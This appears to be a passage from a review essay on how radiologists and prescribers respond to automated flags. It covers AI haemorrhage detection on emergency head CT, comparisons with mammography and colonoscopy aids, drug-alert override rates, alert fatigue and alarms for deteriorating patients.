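In emergency departments, AI software checks head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. Its flags are correct far more often than those in breast screening. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* gives results for three products used for more than 15 months in one city's radiology service. Together, the products made 1,056 correct flags and 293 false ones, so 78% were correct. About a third of the scans in this analysis showed bleeding.

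The odds that a flag is correct are much better than in mammography, even after a radiologist has judged the scan normal. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* examined 3,902 emergency scans. The first radiologist missed 24 haemorrhages that at least one of the three programs flagged. No more than 209 scans without bleeding had a flag from any program, so the odds that a flag was correct after that radiologist's normal reading were at least 1 to 9. A second radiologist caught 16 of the 24. The other eight were not dismissals, because the researchers made the comparison after the scans had been read.

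Two smaller sets of results also suggest that few flagged haemorrhages go unreported. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, residents missed 12 haemorrhages, six of which the AI had flagged, and the AI made 101 false flags. Senior radiologists missed none of the haemorrhages the AI flagged. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* describes one trauma patient whose haemorrhage the AI flagged but whose scan the radiologist reported as normal, along with 46 false flags. The odds that a flag was correct were therefore at least 1 to 17 after a resident's normal reading and 1 to 46 after a normal final report.

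These counts depend on who decided which marks were correct. Surgeons rarely operate on a small haemorrhage, so researchers usually rely on other radiologists to confirm it. If those radiologists also reject a faint but real haemorrhage, researchers count the AI's mark as a false positive rather than a correct mark that was dismissed.

It is also often unclear whether the radiologist saw the flag. In one case from the city service, a radiologist's report on a patient who had fallen left out bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer covering, although the AI had outlined it. The radiologist may have disagreed with the outline or never opened it. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes a system that moved suspicious scans up the reading list without telling radiologists which ones, so they had no flag to dismiss.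 The system cut the median time to a report for non-urgent scans from 512 to 19 minutes. To count dismissals, hospitals would need to record when a radiologist opened the AI's result as well as what the final report said.

### What differs between the tasks

The next table compares the odds that a mark or flag is correct when the reader has found nothing suspicious there. For colonoscopy, Chung's endoscopists found 0.75 adenomas per patient without AI. Studies that Chung cites suggest endoscopists miss about a quarter of adenomas, which would leave roughly 0.25 per patient. Those studies also counted 27 false boxes per colonoscopy, only about 1.6 of which were relevant to the endoscopist. The odds that a box is correct would be about 1 to 110 counting all false boxes, or 1 to 6 counting only the relevant ones. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because some missed adenomas never come into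 view.

| Task | Odds that a mark or flag is correct | What follows if the reader accepts it | How a wrong dismissal may come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, 0.12 false marks per examination | 1 to 270 | Recall and further tests | Cancer diagnosed months or years later |
| Chest X-ray, 2010 experiment | 1 to 25 | Usually a CT scan | Cancer diagnosed months or years later |
| Colonoscopy | 1 to 110, or 1 to 6 for relevant boxes | A closer look, then removal | A later colonoscopy or cancer |
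| Head CT | At least 1 to 46 | A second opinion or repeat scan | Symptoms, a repeat scan or another reader |

The chest readers rejected 80% of the correct marks on cancers they had missed, even though a mark was far more likely to be correct than in breast screening, so the rarity of cancer can't be the only cause. Marks would be less likely to be correct in ordinary practice, where far fewer than 46 in 111 people have cancer.

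Marks are also easier to check in endoscopy than on chest X-rays. An endoscopist can wash the spot and look again within seconds, and can remove a small polyp to find out what it is. A radiologist looking at a chest X-ray can't get a better view without sending the patient for a CT scan. This difference should make endoscopists more willing to act on a doubtful mark, but the effect is hard to measure because the endoscopist's own decision usually determines whether the mark counts as correct.

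Radiologists can learn from their mistakes most easily on head CT, because a serious missed haemorrhage often becomes apparent within days. Many of the false flags also have familiar causes. In the comparison with residents, 35 of the 101 false flags came from thickening of the membranes around the brain and 10 from calcifications. A radiologist who recognizes these can reject them without dismissing other marks more readily. On a chest X-ray, a faint tumour can look much like the crossing of a rib and a blood vessel, and the Amsterdam readers were no better at telling them apart after seeing the answers.

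## Overridden alerts in prescribing and patient monitoring

A doctor who orders a drug electronically may see an alert that the drug is unsafe for the patient. Like the German safety net for mammograms, the alert contradicts a decision the doctor has just made, and the doctor can change the decision or override the alert. Doctors override most of these alerts, but it is much harder to find out how many of the overridden alerts were right.

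### From rule to override

Prescribing alerts come from a database of rules, such as maximum doses and lists of dangerous drug combinations. When a doctor enters an order, the software compares it with the patient's other drugs, allergies and age, and in some systems with laboratory results. If the order breaks a rule, a window interrupts the doctor, who must cancel, change or confirm the order.

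The antipsychotic haloperidol can lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover, as measured on a heart tracing. A very long interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, so an alert appears when a doctor prescribes haloperidol to a patient who already takes another drug with the same effect. The doctor may override the alert because the patient is badly agitated, has tolerated the combination before and is on a heart monitor.

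Some systems let a doctor dismiss an alert with one click, while others ask for a reason or a password. In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs (2009) also describes a system in which nobody could override a penicillin allergy alert. She points out that doctors may override an alert because they did not read it, misunderstood it, clicked the wrong button, or decided that the drug's benefits outweigh the risk. In a survey she cites, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them. Obeying an alert can also be a mistake if it leads the doctor to cancel a drug the patient needs.

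How difficult the software makes it to override an alert seems to matter a great deal. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a hospital with three levels of alert. The system intercepted 97% of the prescriptions that set off a mandatory alert, 54% of those with a warning and 1% of those with a reminder. The hospital set the level by type of problem, so some of this difference reflects how serious the problems were.

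### Override rates

In a 2006 review of 17 papers, van der Sijs and her colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Rates have changed little since. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and found an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three English cardiology wards, who overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

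Many researchers attribute these rates to alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many irrelevant alerts also ignore relevant ones. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, argue that an override rate can't show whether clinicians have alert fatigue. They reason that fatigued clinicians would override all types of alert at similar rates, so a high rate for one type may instead mean that clinicians misjudge that risk or that the alert is badly designed. Of the 22 systematic reviews they examined, only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue and only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

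### How reviewers judge an override

Two reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, judge whether an override was appropriate by reading the patient's chart and applying written criteria for that type of alert. They may accept an override if the patient has taken the same drug combination safely before, or if the doctor planned suitable monitoring. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that the most common reasons doctors gave were "will monitor" and earlier tolerance.

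In the studies that Poly and colleagues covered, reviewers within a study agreed closely on which overrides were appropriate. Their kappa scores, which measure agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. But this shows only that the reviewers applied their criteria consistently. Two studies of interaction alerts for outpatients between 2009 and 2011 reached very different conclusions. According to Poly's review, Nanji and colleagues judged 12% of the overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* puts the figure at 68% of 496 overrides, even though it sampled them from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. The criteria, or the alerts that the teams chose to review, must have differed a lot.

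Some reviews find that very few alerts deserved any action. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers judged the alerts separately from the doctors' responses. They found 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, but the researchers had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

Even alerts in the most serious category can be mostly irrelevant. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts at a teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Half of all the alerts were for combining two kinds of blood thinner. Some false alerts occurred because the software looked for interactions over too long a period, so it could treat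 two drugs as a combination when the patient was switching from one to the other.

### Allergy, interaction, dose and kidney alerts

The figures that Poly and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate of how often clinicians override correct alerts. The next table uses two of the studies, Nanji's study of outpatients and Wong and colleagues' study of intensive care patients in Boston. The last column is calculated from the other two.

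| Type of alert | Patients | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Right alerts overridden, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | Outpatients | 77% | 92% | 22% |
| Allergy | Intensive care | 84% | 83% | 46% |
| Interaction | Outpatients | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Interaction | Intensive care | 92% | 82% | 67% |
| Kidney function | Outpatients | 78% | 12% | 76% |
| Kidney function | Intensive care | 97% | 88% | 81% |
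| Dose | Intensive care | 97% | 44% | 94% |
| Patient's age | Outpatients | 79% | 39% | 70% |
| Patient's age | Intensive care | 2% | 14% | 2% |

In intensive care, clinicians overrode 919 of every 1,000 interaction alerts and accepted 81. Reviewers judged 18% of the overrides, or about 165, inappropriate. An alert counts as correct if the clinician should have acted on it. If all 81 accepted alerts were correct, clinicians overrode 165 of 246 correct alerts, or 67%. The share is higher if some of the accepted alerts were wrong.

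These estimates are only as reliable as the reviewers' criteria. Under the criteria in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the minimum for interaction alerts in outpatients would be 32% instead of 57%. The intensive care reviewers also judged only selected kinds of alert, including just 41 dose alerts and 21 age alerts, whereas the override rates cover every alert of each type.

Still, the table shows that reporting only the share of overrides that were appropriate can be misleading. In intensive care, 88% of the kidney overrides were appropriate, but clinicians overrode at least four in five of the correct kidney alerts. They accepted so few alerts of any kind that this share could hardly have been lower.

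Allergy overrides are usually appropriate because allergy records are often imprecise. In the intensive care study, 99 of the allergy overrides were for paracetamol. In 89 of these, the recorded allergy was to a product that combined paracetamol with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone, so the patient may have reacted to the other drug.

The two studies' findings differ most on kidney alerts, partly because the alerts were different. Half of the overridden kidney alerts in intensive care were for potassium and magnesium, and Wong's team considered these alerts clinically insignificant. The hospital's previous system, which its own staff had built and refined, had no such alerts. When the hospital moved to a commercial system in 2015, the total number of alerts rose about fivefold.

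Many American hospitals have made a similar change. According to AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a US government review, the early successes came from systems hospitals had developed and tested for their own patients. A 2009 law gave hospitals incentives to adopt certified electronic records. Most alerts now come from vendors and are less tailored to each hospital.

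A low rate of appropriate overrides can also be misleading when clinicians override few alerts. In intensive care, reviewers judged 86% of the overrides of age alerts inappropriate, the worst result for any type of alert there, but clinicians had overridden only about 2% of those alerts. Wong's team suggests that clinicians accepted the rest because the alerts were more specific to the patient.

Nanji's team also studied hospital inpatients. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) reports that clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. Nearly all the overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, but most of those involving kidney function or age were not. The alerts came from an older system that the hospital had built itself, so the results may not apply to commercial systems.

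### Harm after an override

Wong's team reviewed the charts of patients who received a drug despite an alert and found 56 possible or definite adverse events after 1,636 overrides. The rate was 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. But inappropriate overrides were much less common, and the published rates imply that about three-quarters of the adverse events followed overrides that the reviewers considered appropriate.

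Only four of the 56 events were definitely due to the drug. The most common event was a long QT interval, which often causes no symptoms. In the most serious case, a doctor overrode an alert about adding the antidepressant trazodone to the HIV drug ritonavir for a patient whose QT interval was already very long on admission. The patient later had a cardiac arrest and died. The reviewers thought the override might have contributed, but such a sick patient could have had the arrest anyway.

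Older studies also found that harm was uncommon. In three that van der Sijs cites, adverse events followed 2.3% to 6% of overrides. Two of these studies assessed whether the events were preventable. Preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other.

It is uncertain whether drug interaction alerts protect patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, pooled eight studies, seven of them randomized trials, with 43,413 patients in total. Alerts changed what doctors prescribed but had no clear effect on the adverse interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). That interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and some harm. As with the early CAD cohorts, frequent overrides would make any benefit smaller and harder to detect.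 AHRQ's review, which covers a wider range of medication alerts, is more positive. It found moderate evidence that alerts reduce medication errors and weaker evidence that they prevent adverse events.

### More alerts and repeated alerts

The most detailed evidence on alert volume comes from *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), which compared 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who received different numbers of alerts. Together they received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and 2013. Each additional reminder per visit lowered the chance that a clinician would accept a reminder by 30%. A rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient lowered that chance by another 10%. The number of patients a clinician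 saw made no difference to acceptance.

The 30% drop in acceptance may reflect limited time more than distrust. A typical clinician received about three reminders per visit and accepted about 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, so the clinician would act on almost the same number. However, patients with more reminders also tend to be sicker, and the study could only roughly adjust for this.

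The results for drug alerts were similar but less certain, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of these alerts. Clinicians who overrode the first alert of a series overrode 99.9% of the repeats, which is barely above the overall override rate. More surprisingly, clinicians who accepted the first alert still overrode 58% of the repeats.

Repeated alerts often concern drugs that the patient has already taken. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* reports an odds ratio of 0.03 for accepting an interaction alert if the patient had received the drug before. At that ratio, clinicians who accepted 20% of alerts about drugs new to the patient would accept fewer than 1% of alerts about drugs the patient had already received.

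Alerts based on patients' genes show the same effect. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers more slowly. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken these painkillers before, but only 4% of the alerts for other patients. The genetic result was equally valid in both groups. Earlier use is some evidence that a patient tolerates a drug, much as a lack of change in a spot on a mammogram is some evidence that the spot is harmless. However, earlier use is less reassuring about harms that develop slowly.

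Clinicians might also pay less attention to an alert simply because they have seen it many times. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no general decline in acceptance. Acceptance fell only for a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated as the season went on. But they also cite a study of clinical trial recruitment alerts in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

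None of these acceptance rates separates correct alerts from incorrect ones. A study of interactions with the blood thinner warfarin, which Ancker and colleagues also cite, comes closer because expert reviewers identified which overrides were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. This supports the idea that irrelevant alerts cause clinicians to override important ones, although patients who set off many alerts may also be harder to treat safely.

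### Removing low-value alerts

If irrelevant alerts cause inappropriate overrides, removing them should improve responses to the remaining alerts. At one children's hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. The share of alerts they accepted doubled from 7% to 14%, but their behaviour may not have changed. If they had accepted 70 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode, they would still accept the same 70, which is 14% of the remaining 500. A better test would compare responses to the same important alerts before and after the irrelevant ones were removed.

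Deciding which alerts to remove is also hard. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists which of 24 alerts that doctors often overrode could safely be turned off in their hospital, and found only a few. In another of her studies, adding the level of seriousness to the alert text left doctors better informed but led them to override more alerts. Better information doesn't necessarily lower the override rate, since it may help doctors recognize the alerts that don't matter.

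Better timing is another possible improvement. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. One mentioned a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status. Such an alert may be correct and important but still interrupt other work.

### Alarms for deteriorating patients

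Monitoring systems track a patient's pulse, breathing and other vital signs and sound an alarm when the readings suggest the patient is getting worse. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Frequent false alarms led some nurses and doctors to ignore alarms, including some that could have signalled real deterioration, and some staff turned alarms off.

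Unanswered alarms are easier to count than true alarms that staff wrongly dismissed. Suppose software warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a nurse responds early enough to keep the patient from getting worse. The alarm may later seem false because nothing happened. In another patient, a doctor may have started antibiotics before the alarm, so dismissing it does no harm even though the patient has sepsis. To count wrong dismissals, reviewers would have to judge what each patient needed when the alarm sounded, and would need a record of what staff were already doing.

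These alarms are easier to check than most mammography marks because a nurse can repeat a measurement at the bedside within minutes, whereas a radiologist must recall the woman to learn more.

### Why an override is not the same as a dismissal

A prescribing alert can apply its rule correctly and still be irrelevant to the patient, whereas a mark on a cancer is correct because the cancer is there. For example, two drugs may interact, but the patient may have taken them together safely for years. In one study that van der Sijs cites, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override a valid alert.

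An override also doesn't always mean the doctor rejected the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 742 times out of 1,243. The most common reason, given 283 times, was that they would measure the blood pressure again. Others planned to review the chart or talk to the patient first. Some of these doctors may have followed the advice later, but the software would still have counted an override.

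The closest equivalent to a dismissal rate comes from a New York hospital whose software checked drug doses for patients with poor kidney function. According to van der Sijs's review, doctors there overrode 68% of all the alerts but only 48% of the true ones. About 39% of the alerts were false, which implies that doctors overrode nearly all of those. They therefore told true alerts from false ones far better than the London panels did with the software's flags on later cancers. Mammogram readers judging a faint shadow have no equivalent of the recommended limit that doctors can check a dose against.

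Even these true alerts had only identified a dose above the recommended limit, which a doctor may have had good reason to exceed. If the override was appropriate, the patient received the best treatment available. A radiologist may also have good reason to dismiss a correct mark, but the woman still has an untreated cancer.
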